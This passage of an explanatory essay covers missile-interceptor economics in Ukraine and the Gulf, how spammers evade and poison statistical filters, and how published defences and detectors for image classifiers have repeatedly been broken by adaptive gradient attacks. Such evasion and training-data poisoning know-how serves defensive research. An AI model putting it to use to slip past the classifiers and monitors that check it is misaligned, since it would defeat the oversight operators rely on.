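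On 30 October the United States also approved the sale of 500 new PAC-3s for $2.1 billion, with Canada, Germany and Norway paying. Zelenskyy expects to wait several years for them. Even without the delays in Washington, Lockheed could not make enough interceptors to keep up with Russia's missile production. Korshak (2026), in *The US' PAC-3 Missile Is Too Costly and Produced Too Slowly*, estimates that Russia makes roughly twice as many ballistic missiles as Lockheed makes interceptors. If a crew fires two interceptors at each missile, Lockheed's entire output would be enough for about a quarter of the missiles Russia makes, and Ukraine is only one of many customers.

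### What the price comparison leaves out

Reports on these wars often compare the price of a Patriot interceptor with that of a Shahed, the Iranian attack drone that Russia also builds. Korte (2026) gives about $4 million for the interceptor and $50,000 for the drone, a cost-exchange ratio of 80 to 1, which makes the defence look hopeless.

However, CSIS's April analysis found that American forces had fired Patriots at drones only in rare cases, though the Gulf states may have done so early in the war. Against drones, American and Gulf forces used guns mounted on helicopters and aircraft, and air-to-air missiles, some of which cost $1 million, still 20 times the price of the drone. American forces used Patriots mainly against ballistic missiles, so the price of a Shahed is the wrong comparison for most of the Patriots they fired.

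The ratio also ignores what the drone would have hit. Suppose a Patriot has an even chance of stopping a drone that would otherwise strike its target. Firing it prevents half the damage on average, so a $4 million shot pays for itself if the damage would exceed $8 million. A power station easily passes that test, and so does a THAAD radar, since the United States had received only 13 of them. On 10 October an attack by the Houthis, an Iranian-backed group in Yemen, killed at least 13 people and wounded more than 300 at Riyadh's main airport, the Hindustan Times reports. No government would have refused to stop it because the interceptor cost more than the weapon. (Saudi Arabia has Patriots, but a battery does not cover a full circle, and an analyst thought that those facing Iran might have struggled against missiles from Yemen.)

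When a crew cannot replace its interceptors, the damage a later missile will do because the launcher is empty matters more than the price of the interceptor. A crew with plenty of Patriots might sensibly fire one, at $4 million, at a drone heading for a warehouse, but a crew with only ten left should probably save it for the next Iskander. Park warns in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that American forces may also have to take more risks with what they let through.

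Attackers also run short of missiles, or at least fire fewer. Iran fired 500 ballistic missiles in four days, or 125 a day. If American Patriots alone had fired two interceptors at each one, the prewar stock would have lasted a little over nine days. But after a week Iran's ballistic missile launches had fallen by 90%, and at that rate the same stock would last about three months. CSIS says the United States had enough interceptors for the war because of this fall. Launches could have fallen because launchers were destroyed, stocks were dwindling or Iran chose to hold missiles back, and the launch figures don't show which. Iran was still firing in July, so it had not run out.

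Destroying a launcher saves the interceptors that the defender would have needed against the launcher's remaining missiles, but the strikes can be expensive too. Before the ceasefire, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets of all kinds and used about 1,100 long-range air-launched missiles, which cost $2.6 million each, or nearly $2.9 billion in total. Once they had destroyed Iranian air defences, they could fly closer and drop guided bombs that cost less than $100,000 each.

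Ukraine would also like to destroy Russian launchers instead of having to intercept their missiles, but it has no comparable freedom to fly over Russia. Zelenskyy has asked for help getting Elon Musk's permission to use the Starlink satellite network for targeting there. Despite any Ukrainian strikes, Russia could still fire about four ballistic or hypersonic missiles a day through the autumn.

### Cheaper ways to stop drones

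Cheap defences work best against slow drones, which make up most of the incoming targets. Ukraine uses mobile gun crews, electronic jamming and small interceptor drones, as well as aircraft and missiles. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 7,143 attack drones and decoys among the interceptions, and 11 Iskander-type ballistic missiles.

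Ukraine's General Staff says its forces stopped 83% of more than 1,900 drones in the week from 22 to 28 November, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. They stopped 91% of the propeller-driven Shaheds and decoys but only 77% of the newer jet-powered Shaheds, which made up nearly 60% of the total. These figures imply that about 255 jet drones got through, compared with roughly 70 others. The percentages include decoys, so they do not give the exact share of explosives that Ukraine kept out.

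Russia's jet-powered drones are an adaptation to Ukraine's cheap interceptor drones. They fly at about 400 kilometres an hour, which leaves crews less time to react. According to UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026), interceptor operators told the BBC that some Shaheds had become too fast to catch and were getting deeper into the country. Ukraine can build faster interceptors, but these will probably cost more. Russia presumably pays more for jet-powered drones too, so the change alone does not show which side has the cost advantage.

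American forces have small interceptor drones, called Coyote and Roadrunner, and a laser-guided helicopter rocket, but they had too few cheap interceptors for Iran's opening attacks. They also have rapid-fire, radar-controlled guns. CSIS rates these as excellent for protecting a single site but of limited use in towns, because the shells fall back to the ground. The guns also have a short range, so a city would need a great many of them.

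Lasers could have the lowest cost per shot because each shot uses only electricity, and they don't run out of ammunition in the ordinary sense. But the beam has to stay on a drone long enough to burn through an important part, so a group of drones arriving together can still saturate a laser. Cloud, smoke and dust also weaken the beam. Lasers have yet to be proven at scale in Ukraine, where the ministry does not mention them among the weapons used for October's interceptions.

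None of these weapons can replace Patriot against an Iskander. A gun crew or a small drone has almost no time to react to a missile diving at several times the speed of sound, and small projectiles may not stop a heavy warhead that is already falling. Ukraine is developing a cheaper system against ballistic missiles, called Freya, but it was still a proposal in August. Cheap defences let a commander save Patriots for ballistic missiles, but this helped Ukraine less and less as its launchers ran out of interceptors. In October, Ukraine's forces shot down more than 7,000 drones and decoys, but *How can Ukraine defend against 190 ballistic missiles a month?* (Axe, 2026) estimates that they stopped only 7% of the ballistic missiles.

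## Spam filters and senders who rewrite their mail

Checking the billionth message of the day takes a mail filter about as little computation as checking the first, so people who send spam gain little from trying to exhaust a filter and have concentrated on evading it. They can change their wording for free, and they have a business to protect. When filters began treating "Viagra" as a sign of spam, senders wrote "vi@gra" instead. They also added words to their adverts that filters had found mostly in legitimate mail.

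### How a filter adds up words

The standard filter of the early 2000s was naive Bayes, which learns from messages that people have already sorted into spam and legitimate mail. For each word, it compares how often the word appears in the two piles. To judge a new message, it starts from the odds that any message is spam and multiplies them by the ratio for each word. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

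score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + the sum over all words of log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

Suppose that half of all mail is spam, so the score starts at zero, and that the logarithms are to base 2, so each extra point doubles the odds that a message is spam. Four words might then have these scores:

| Word | Where it is more common | Points |
|---|---|---|
| pills | 16 times as common in spam | +4 |
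| discount | 4 times as common in spam | +2 |
| agenda | 4 times as common in legitimate mail | −2 |
| minutes | 4 times as common in legitimate mail | −2 |

An advert containing "pills" and "discount" scores 6, which means odds of 64 to 1 that it is spam. A filter that blocks everything above 3, or 8 to 1, will block the advert. If the sender adds "agenda" and "minutes" at the bottom, the score drops to 2 and the filter lets the advert through with its sales pitch unchanged.

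The method is "naive" because it treats each word as evidence independent of the words around it. Adding "agenda minutes" to the end of a pill advert would make a person more suspicious, but it can only lower the filter's spam score.

### Good-word attacks

In 2005, Lowd and Meek measured in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* how many innocent words a sender must add to get spam past a filter. They trained two filters, naive Bayes and maximum entropy, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both add up word scores, but the maximum entropy filter's scores are chosen to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. The table gives the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam through.

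| How the sender chooses words | Test messages sent | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common English words | None | 898–1,920 | 845–2,110 |
| Words much more common in ordinary text than in spam | None | 112–257 | 149–735 |
| Any words that lower the score in tests | 3,083 / 4,262 | 59 | 20 |
| The strongest words found in tests | 61,982 / 68,987 | 29 | 9 |

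Adding random dictionary words made a message more likely to be caught, because so many spammers had already tried it that an arbitrary word had become a mild sign of spam. The first two rows show ranges because the results depend on where the sender gets the word counts. Old Reuters news articles gave the best list against the naive Bayes filter and the worst against the maximum entropy filter.

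Sending test messages makes the attack far more efficient. The sender first finds a message that the filter only just blocks, so that adding one good word gets it through, and then tries words on it one at a time. Nine words were enough to get spam past the maximum entropy filter because it gave some words very large scores. It had been the more accurate filter before the attack, missing 31% less spam, so a static test would have favoured it even though it was easier to beat.

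Lowd and Meek set both filters to a false positive rate of 10%, which is far too high for real use, although they blamed some of those errors on users who had mislabelled their mail. The high rate probably made the filters look harder to evade than they would be in practice. When the researchers briefly tried 5%, the attacks worked even better.

Whether 60,000 test messages are worth sending depends on how much spam will follow. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 reasonable for a spammer trying to get ten million emails past a filter, but think even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

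The only effective defence the two researchers found was to retrain the filter often. In their test, a sender could add up to 100 words from a list of 1,000. Before retraining, adding these words cut the amount of spam that the naive Bayes filter blocked by 63% to 87%, and it got nearly all spam past the maximum entropy filter. The researchers then retrained both filters on 5,000 recent messages, including altered spam, and gave these messages extra weight. Both filters then blocked about as much spam as before the attack.

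That result looks better than it is, because the retrained filters apparently faced the same word lists as before. A real sender would start testing again and build a new list. Lowd and Meek "assume (and hope!)" that the operator can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. They expected other defences to fail. If the filter sometimes gives a false answer on purpose, the sender can repeat each test and average the results. If it looks for lists of unrelated words, the sender can hide the words in plausible sentences, which Lowd and Meek already suggested writing with a language model.

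Retraining also lets attackers send mail to influence what the filter learns. In experiments on the SpamBayes filter, Nelson found that an attacker who controls 1% of the training messages can make the filter unusable. The attacker fills spam with ordinary words, so the filter starts to treat those words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate mail. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a proposed remedy in which the filter treats common words as neutral and relies on words that an outsider is unlikely to know a particular person uses. These words differ from user to user. Lowd and Meek could not build personal filters because each Hotmail volunteer had labelled too few messages, so the sender in their study had to beat only one filter, shared by all users.

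### A filter that expects the disguise

Retraining reacts to changes that senders have already made. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues tried to predict these changes by treating filtering as a game. The sender gains something if a spam message gets through but loses something with each alteration, such as sales when the wording changes. In the main experiments, a success was worth 20 units and each added word subtracted one. The sender looks for the changes that get the message past an ordinary naive Bayes filter with the smallest loss, and sends the message unchanged if that loss would outweigh the gain.

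The new filter reverses this calculation. When a message x′ arrives, the filter works out which original spam messages a sender would have turned into x′ and adds up their probabilities:

P(x′ arrives | spam) = the sum of P(x | spam) over every x that the sender would send as x′

In the earlier example, the message with "pills", "discount", "agenda" and "minutes" has fairly innocent word scores. But a sender who started with the plain pill advert would have produced exactly this message, so the filter adds the advert's probability to the message's own and may block it. The calculation also helps legitimate senders whose mail looks like spam, because a competent spammer would have disguised such a message, so an undisguised one is less likely to be spam.

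Dalvi and colleagues compared their new filter with ordinary naive Bayes on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of the spam messages in their original form and all 481 after the sender added words. The new filter missed 93 of the altered messages and blocked no legitimate mail. When the sender instead replaced words with synonyms, the new filter missed 164 spam messages and ordinary naive Bayes missed 408.

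These results depend on generous assumptions about what each side knows. The sender knows the old filter completely, including every word score, and always finds the best disguise, but does not know that the operator has switched to a new filter. The operator knows the sender's costs and gains. Lowd and Meek objected that real spammers know less about the filter and do not act optimally, but may well notice that it has changed. Their *Adversarial Learning* studied an attacker who has to learn about the filter by experiment instead. The 93 misses do not show how the new filter would perform against an adaptive attack, because the sender never adjusts to it.

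Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue for several rounds, with a sender who approximated each new filter by a naive Bayes model. The game never settled when the sender could only add words. The sender used the words that the filter most strongly associated with legitimate mail until the filter learned to associate them with spam. The sender then dropped those words, the filter came to treat them as innocent again, and two rounds later the sender resumed using them.

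### What 350 million messages earned

If neither side can win on wording, the outcome depends on how much each round costs the sender. In spring 2008, researchers got a rare look at the finances of spam by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked home and office computers that sent it. They changed the links in messages that passed through their own machines, so that anyone who clicked on a pharmacy advert reached a harmless copy of the shop, where the researchers could count visitors.

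| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Addresses targeted over 26 days | 347,590,389 |
| Messages accepted by receiving mail servers (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 |
| Value of those purchases | $2,731.88 |

Researchers counted 28 sales from spam sent through the Storm network, or one for every 12 million messages. They saw only about 1.5% of Storm's traffic, so the whole campaign may have taken in about $7,000 a day. These figures could be far from typical because they come from so few sales on a single network, and nobody knows whether all 28 customers would have completed their orders.

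The revenue was just under $8 per million messages. At the time, spammers reportedly charged outside customers a little under $80 to send a million, ten times that revenue. Storm's operators therefore probably sent the pharmacy spam for their own profit, using other people's computers and electricity. Even a charge of a thousandth of a cent per message, or $10 per million, would have exceeded their revenue.

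Online pharmacies typically paid independent spammers a commission and handled the payments and deliveries themselves. In slides on these affiliate programmes, Savage (2013) puts profit at 16.3% of revenue, so a one-fifth rise in costs would eliminate it. A business like this can tolerate a filter that stops nearly all its messages only while sending more costs almost nothing.

### Charging for each message

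In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed limiting bulk mail by requiring the sender's computer to do some work for each message. In the best-known version, hashcash, the computer has to find a number that, combined with the recipient's address and the time, produces a code beginning with enough zeros. The only way to find one is to try many numbers, but the recipient can check the answer almost instantly. Somebody who writes a few emails a day would barely notice the work, while a spammer would need far more computers.

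Laurie and Clayton, in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004), calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable. They first considered a spammer who buys computers, at a running cost of about $1 a day each. Spammers had once charged as much as a tenth of a cent per message, and Laurie and Clayton thought that price could return. At that price, the puzzle would have to limit each machine to 2,000 messages a day, or one every 43 seconds. That limit is about 33 times the 60 or so legitimate emails that the average computer sent each day outside mailing lists. But some computers would solve the puzzle four times as fast as others, which reduces the margin to about eight times the average.

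A second calculation assumed that spammers steal computing power. With a million hijacked machines, reducing spam to 1% of legitimate mail would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, about four times the legitimate average, so each puzzle would have to take nearly six minutes.

Legitimate senders differ too much for such a small margin to work. Laurie and Clayton looked at a day's mail from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. Depending on where the daily limit was set, 0.6% to 1.6% of them exceeded it. But many people switch on a computer just before they write, while spammers' machines run all night. Applied by the hour, the limits would have held up 5% to 13% of customers.

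The Storm figures weaken the first calculation. At $8 per million messages, a machine that costs $1 a day has to send about 127,000 messages to break even, and a puzzle that takes less than a second to solve would prevent that. The figures don't affect the second calculation, because Storm ran entirely on other people's computers.

Adam Back, the inventor of hashcash, pointed out that senders might have to solve a computational puzzle only when they first write to somebody. Laurie accepted in *Proof-of-work analysis* (2004) that this could change the numbers, but said it would also bring many complications. Debin Liu and Jean Camp argued in 2006 that puzzles could work if their difficulty varied from one sender to another, but according to a reply on the blog jl.ly (2006), they would still fail on an internet full of hijacked machines. Varying the difficulty also requires the recipient to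 know which senders to trust, and a recipient who knows that can often block the bad ones without a puzzle.

### Reputation, identity and payment

Mail providers built systems to judge senders. A receiving server can look up the address of the computer contacting it and refuse the connection if that computer has recently sent spam. Rewriting the text does not help the sender pass this check, because the server can block the computer before receiving the message. Of the Storm machines that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on one widely used blocklist, and most of those were on it before the researchers saw them receive any spam to send. The other listed machines were typically added within an hour and a half. Mail servers accepted fewer than a quarter of the pharmacy messages, though dead addresses account for some of the loss.

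A blocklist of computers fails when spammers can keep hijacking new ones, and early email also let anyone put any name in the "from" line. To prevent this forgery, a domain's owner can authenticate its mail by publishing a list of the servers allowed to send it and adding a cryptographic signature to each message. The recipient's provider can then link each message to its domain and keep a record of the mail that domain sends. Spammers can authenticate their own domains, but each new domain costs money and starts without a good record.

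Since February 2024, Google and Yahoo have required bulk senders to authenticate their mail, offer a one-click way to unsubscribe and keep spam complaints low. Google applies these rules to anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses. The rules put the burden on high-volume senders, as hashcash was meant to, without making ordinary users' computers solve a puzzle for each message.

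Spammers are also vulnerable through the banks that process their payments. Researchers bought goods advertised in spam and found that banks in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St Kitts and Nevis handled payments for 95% of the products, according to Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011). A spammer can replace a domain name for a dollar or so, but opening a new merchant account can take days or weeks, and few banks want the business. According to Krebs on Security (2012), Visa and MasterCard can warn a merchant's bank after a complaint and impose rising fines if the bank does not act. Slashdot's *Visa and MasterCard Take Fight To Scammers* quotes Krebs as saying that the card networks typically closed an account within a month of a complaint.

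Spammers adapted to this as well. An investigator has to place a test order to learn which bank takes the money, so the payment processors began to screen buyers. McCoy (2016) describes how they combined ordinary anti-fraud software with shared blacklists to let real buyers through and turn away investigators, who now had to get past a classifier themselves. But each genuine customer refused by mistake was a lost sale, and spammers had to send millions of messages to find one customer.

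Google claimed in 2023 that Gmail was still blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day and stopped more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. Outsiders cannot check the percentage, and Google can count only the spam that it or its users recognise. But the percentage is consistent with results from the Storm researchers' test accounts, where fewer than one in 10,000 pharmacy messages reached a Gmail inbox.

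If Google's figures are right, up to 15 million unwanted messages a day may still get through. A pharmacy spammer is close to defeated when so few messages arrive, but the leak matters much more if one of them is a forged invoice written for a particular company's accountant. A charge of a tenth of a cent per message would have cost the Storm campaign nearly $350,000, for sales of $2,700, but it would cost someone who sent the accountant a thousand different forgeries only one dollar.

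The other measures also lose much of their force against that attacker. A hijacked account with years of honest mail has a good reputation, and a single message gives a filter little to learn from before the attack succeeds. Closing a merchant account does not affect an attacker who sells nothing. The same is true of a person who wants one dangerous answer from a chatbot, although the chatbot's operator can close the user's account.

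## Image classifiers and the repeated failure of published defences

Anyone who has a copy of an image classifier can find out with a single calculation how each pixel affects its output, whereas a spammer has to send thousands of test messages to learn which words lower a filter's score. This makes image classifiers easy to attack in a laboratory. Since 2013 researchers have published a long series of defences for them, many of which other researchers soon broke.

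Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a neural network assign it a chosen wrong label. (A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes on labelled examples.) They found such a change for every picture they tried, in every network they studied, and people could hardly see it. In one demonstration, they altered randomly chosen pictures that AlexNet, a well-known network, had recognised correctly, and AlexNet then labelled them all as ostriches. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to cause an error.

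Random changes to an image reduce a classifier's accuracy far less than changes calculated to fool it. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Changes about a sixteenth as large, calculated for that network, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Some of the altered digits also fooled other networks, with success rates between pairs of small networks ranging from 2% to 87%.

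Most later tests set a limit, ε, and count how many pictures an attacker can spoil without exceeding it:

x′ = x + η, where every entry of η lies between −ε and +ε

Here x is the original picture, η is the change (a "bounded perturbation") and x′ is the result. A colour picture stores three brightness values for each pixel, usually as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A common limit on the change is 8/255, which lets the attacker turn a value of 120 into anything from 112 to 128. People would still give the picture the same label after such a small change, so testers can count errors without having anyone check the altered pictures.

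### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that even a simple classifier has this weakness. Such a classifier might multiply each pixel's brightness by a weight, add up the results, and answer "seven" if the total is above zero and "three" if it is below. Suppose a picture of a seven has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and the total is +5. An attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every other pixel by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only 0.001, but 10,000 of them lower it by 10, to −5, so the classifier answers "three".

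If the attacker brightened or darkened each pixel at random, most of the changes would cancel out and the score would typically move by about 0.1. Coordinated changes move it by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. The attacker can therefore move the score further on a larger picture without changing any single pixel more than before. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a real classifier that distinguished threes from sevens with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing each pixel by 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. The change is large, but people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white.

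A neural network does not simply add up weighted pixels, but close to any given picture it behaves roughly as if it did. Training already relies on calculating, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the network's error. An attacker can run the same calculation for the pixels. The result, called the gradient, is a list with one slope per pixel. Where the slope is positive, brightening the pixel increases the error, and where it is negative, darkening the pixel does. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

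η = ε × sign(gradient of the error with respect to the pixels)

The approximation gets worse further from the original picture, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, then at Berkeley, built a widely used attack of this type. It searches for the picture that minimises the squared size of the change plus c times a penalty. The penalty shrinks as the classifier gets closer to choosing the label the attacker wants, and c sets the penalty's weight. An attacker facing a new defence can rewrite the penalty so that it also shrinks as the picture gets closer to evading that defence.

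### Hiding the gradient

An attacker who follows the gradient fails if the gradient is missing or wrong, and some early defences seemed to work for this reason. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the probabilities that a first one produced, reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In July 2016 two of its inventors, Papernot and McDaniel, reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also withstood the fast gradient sign method.

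The same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained why the attacks had failed. A network's last step turns its scores for the possible labels into probabilities. If the scores for two likely labels differ by 2, the probabilities are about 88% and 12%, and altering a pixel will shift them slightly. Distillation makes the scores, and the gaps between them, much larger. With a gap of 40, the higher probability is so close to 100% that a computer rounds it to exactly 100%. Altering a pixel slightly then makes no measurable difference, so the gradient, which the attacker uses to decide how to change the image, is zero. Carlini and Wagner scaled the scores back down, made two other small adjustments to a standard attack, and fooled the network on 96.4% of images. A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*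 (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presented three attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation.

Researchers call this effect gradient masking. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes three designs that produce it. Some defences include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding each pixel to one of a few brightness levels. Others add randomness, so the gradient points in a different direction each time. A third group passes the picture through a network many times, which can make the gradient vanish or grow out of control. In each case, the altered pictures that fool the classifier still exist, but the usual way of finding them no longer works. An attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth curve when calculating the gradient, or average the gradient over many random draws.

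According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), a defence is probably masking its gradient if black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail, because a white-box attacker has a full copy of the system and can do everything a black-box attacker can. Researchers collected five signs of this kind, and many began to treat the list as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list is insufficient, because some defences mask the gradient without showing the listed signs.

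### Ten detectors

By 2017 many researchers had turned from trying to classify altered pictures correctly to detecting and rejecting them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from seven papers. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small colour pictures of ten kinds of object. They first ran their own attack as if they did not know about the detectors, then designed a new attack for each one. Even in the first test, six of the ten did much worse than their inventors had believed. Five typical results from both tests follow.

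| Detector | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker who knows the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "altered" label in the classifier (digits) | Catches 98.5% | Always succeeds, with a 10% larger change |
| Second network that reads the first one's inner layers (CIFAR-10) | Catches 81%, with 28% false positives | Succeeds with a 34% larger change, still invisible |
| Comparison with typical training pictures | Works on digits, fails on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds on digits with an 86% larger change, which people begin to notice |
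| Blurring the picture first (digits) | Corrects 80% of the weakest altered pictures | Succeeds with no larger change |
| Repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off | Catches 75% on digits, 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeds 98% of the time, with an 80% larger change on digits and one about five times as large on CIFAR-10, still invisible there |

To beat a classifier and a detector together, Carlini and Wagner treated "detected" as one more label that the combined system could give. They ran their usual attack on the combined system, aiming for a wrong label other than "detected".

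Another detector used a statistical technique to split pictures into components. Altered MNIST digits relied unusually heavily on the minor components, but only because the attacks had slightly brightened the black frame around each digit. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. An attacker could presumably have avoided detection on MNIST by leaving the frame alone.

The detector that switches off random parts of the network came closest to withstanding attack. It runs each picture through the network about 30 times and rejects the picture if the results vary too much. It still caught 60% of the altered pictures from the first attack designed for it, and a less persistent tester might have counted that as a success for the defence. Carlini and Wagner found that the attack had failed because it used a poorly chosen penalty. They then searched for pictures that would fool many random versions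 of the network at once, and this attack succeeded 98% of the time. They called this detector the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken", because defeating it required much larger changes to the pictures.

### The re-tests of 2018 and 2020

Anish Athalye joined Carlini and Wagner to re-test nine defences accepted for the spring 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. These were all the defences at the conference that claimed to withstand white-box attackers but offered no mathematical proof, so the researchers could not have picked out the weak ones. In February, before the conference met, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reported that seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. New attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly. The other two used adversarial training, which held up.

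Researchers proposing new defences responded by designing adaptive attacks on their own work before publishing it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues took thirteen defences that had been tested this way, all from leading conferences, and circumvented every one. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that testers have to tailor each adaptive attack by hand rather than automate it. They had chosen a varied set to illustrate their method, so the result is not a failure rate for all defences. It is still strong evidence that researchers' adaptive tests of their own defences can miss a great deal. Part of the problem may be motive, because researchers who break their own defence have to start again instead of publishing. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues later did a similar exercise on defences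 for language models.

### Training on the worst case

Lowd and Meek's remedy for spam was to retrain the filter on altered messages. Adversarial training builds the same contest into every step of a classifier's training. It looks for the weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: the average over training pictures of [ the maximum over allowed η of J(θ, x + η, y) ]

where y is the correct label and J measures the network's error. The inner part plays the attacker and searches for the most damaging change within the limit. The outer part plays the defender and adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the pictures that the search has just found. The new weights have different weak points, so the search has to start again at the next step.

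Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version of adversarial training using their one-step attack, which had fooled one type of digit classifier 89.4% of the time. Adversarial training reduced that rate to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it above 86%, because random noise rarely hits a weak point. They tested the classifier against the same one-step attack they had used in training. Later versions trained on stronger attacks with many steps. If the search takes ten steps, each update of the weights needs about eleven times as much calculation as in ordinary training.

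RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reports two measures for such classifiers. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered pictures that a model labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after an attacker has searched for the worst change within the limit. The standard test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks, and a picture counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail. As of July 2026, the newest models on the leaderboard dated from 2024. The table lists the leading models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) is the source for the ImageNet row and for the accuracy of the best undefended models. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs.

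| Pictures and limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best undefended model, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

This is real progress, since an ordinary CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard has a robust accuracy of 0% and the best-known adversarially trained model of 2018 reaches 44%. But an attacker can still make today's leading model misclassify about one in five of the pictures it would otherwise get right, without changing any brightness value by more than 8 steps.

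Some of the scores are also too high. AutoAttack runs the same procedure on every model, and RobustBench describes adaptive tests as valuable but too slow to standardise. It restricts which designs can enter and adds adaptive attack results when somebody supplies them. Adaptive attacks lowered one CIFAR-10 model's score from 75.28% to 73.10% and another's from 71.28% to 64.20%. The first model uses a method called MeanSparse, as does the ImageNet leader. The leader's score of 62.12% comes from AutoAttack alone, so an adaptive attack would probably lower it by a few points too. Four defences from 2019 and 2020 are at the bottom of the CIFAR-10 list, with scores under 2%.

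The loss in accuracy from defending a model depends on which undefended model it is compared with. The leading defended CIFAR-10 model is only about one percentage point less accurate than the ordinary network on the leaderboard. The best undefended model is nearly six points more accurate than the defended one, misclassifying 0.5% of clean pictures compared with 6.3%. Bunzel argues that papers on robustness hide this loss by leaving out the undefended figure. However, the best undefended models also have better designs, so adversarial training does not account for the whole gap. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an undefended one of the same or a similar design, the average loss was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include older and weaker models, and for about half of the models across all the tests, Bunzel had to use a related design because nobody had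 published a figure for the exact one.

The leading CIFAR-10 model also needed 300 million synthetic pictures for training, 6,000 times the collection's own 50,000 training pictures. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports that training a very large model on an even bigger collection raised the ImageNet record at the time by 11.4 points. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), however, says that adversarial training scales poorly with model size. Both can be right, because larger models and more data help, but the defender has to run the attacker's search at every step of a training run that already takes a lot of computation.

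### A guarantee within a small radius

A better attack could still lower any of the scores that come from adversarial training. Randomized smoothing offers a guarantee instead. The defender makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh random noise to each, lets the classifier label them all and takes the most common label. If an attacker alters the original picture slightly, the range of noisy copies that the defender might draw stays almost the same, so the vote can shift only a little. When the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the winning label gets at least a share p of the votes, no change smaller than the certified radius R can alter the result:

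R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of a bell curve lies. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.25 and the classifier labels 99% of the noisy copies "cat". Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so R is 0.58. R falls to 0.32 if only 90% of the copies agree, and to zero at 50%.

The radius measures the total change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every brightness value. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so an attacker who spreads a total of 0.58 evenly over them can change each by 2.7 steps out of 255, while the leaderboard allows 8. To guarantee the label against changes of 8 steps to every value, with the same 99% agreement, the defender would need three times as much noise, and few classifiers would still reach that agreement on pictures that noisy. A typical ImageNet picture has about 150,000 values,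 so the same total spread evenly changes each by only 0.4 of a step, less than the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

The defender also has to estimate p from a sample. To be 99.9% sure that p is at least 99%, the defender must have the classifier label about 690 noisy copies and get the same answer every time, so checking one picture takes as much computation as classifying 690. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* lists small radii and heavy computation as the method's main drawbacks, and concludes that no defence yet combines guarantees, practical robustness and scalability. The only verified model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, which uses a different way of proving robustness, has a provable accuracy of 32% at the full 8/255, but it labels only 45% of clean pictures correctly.

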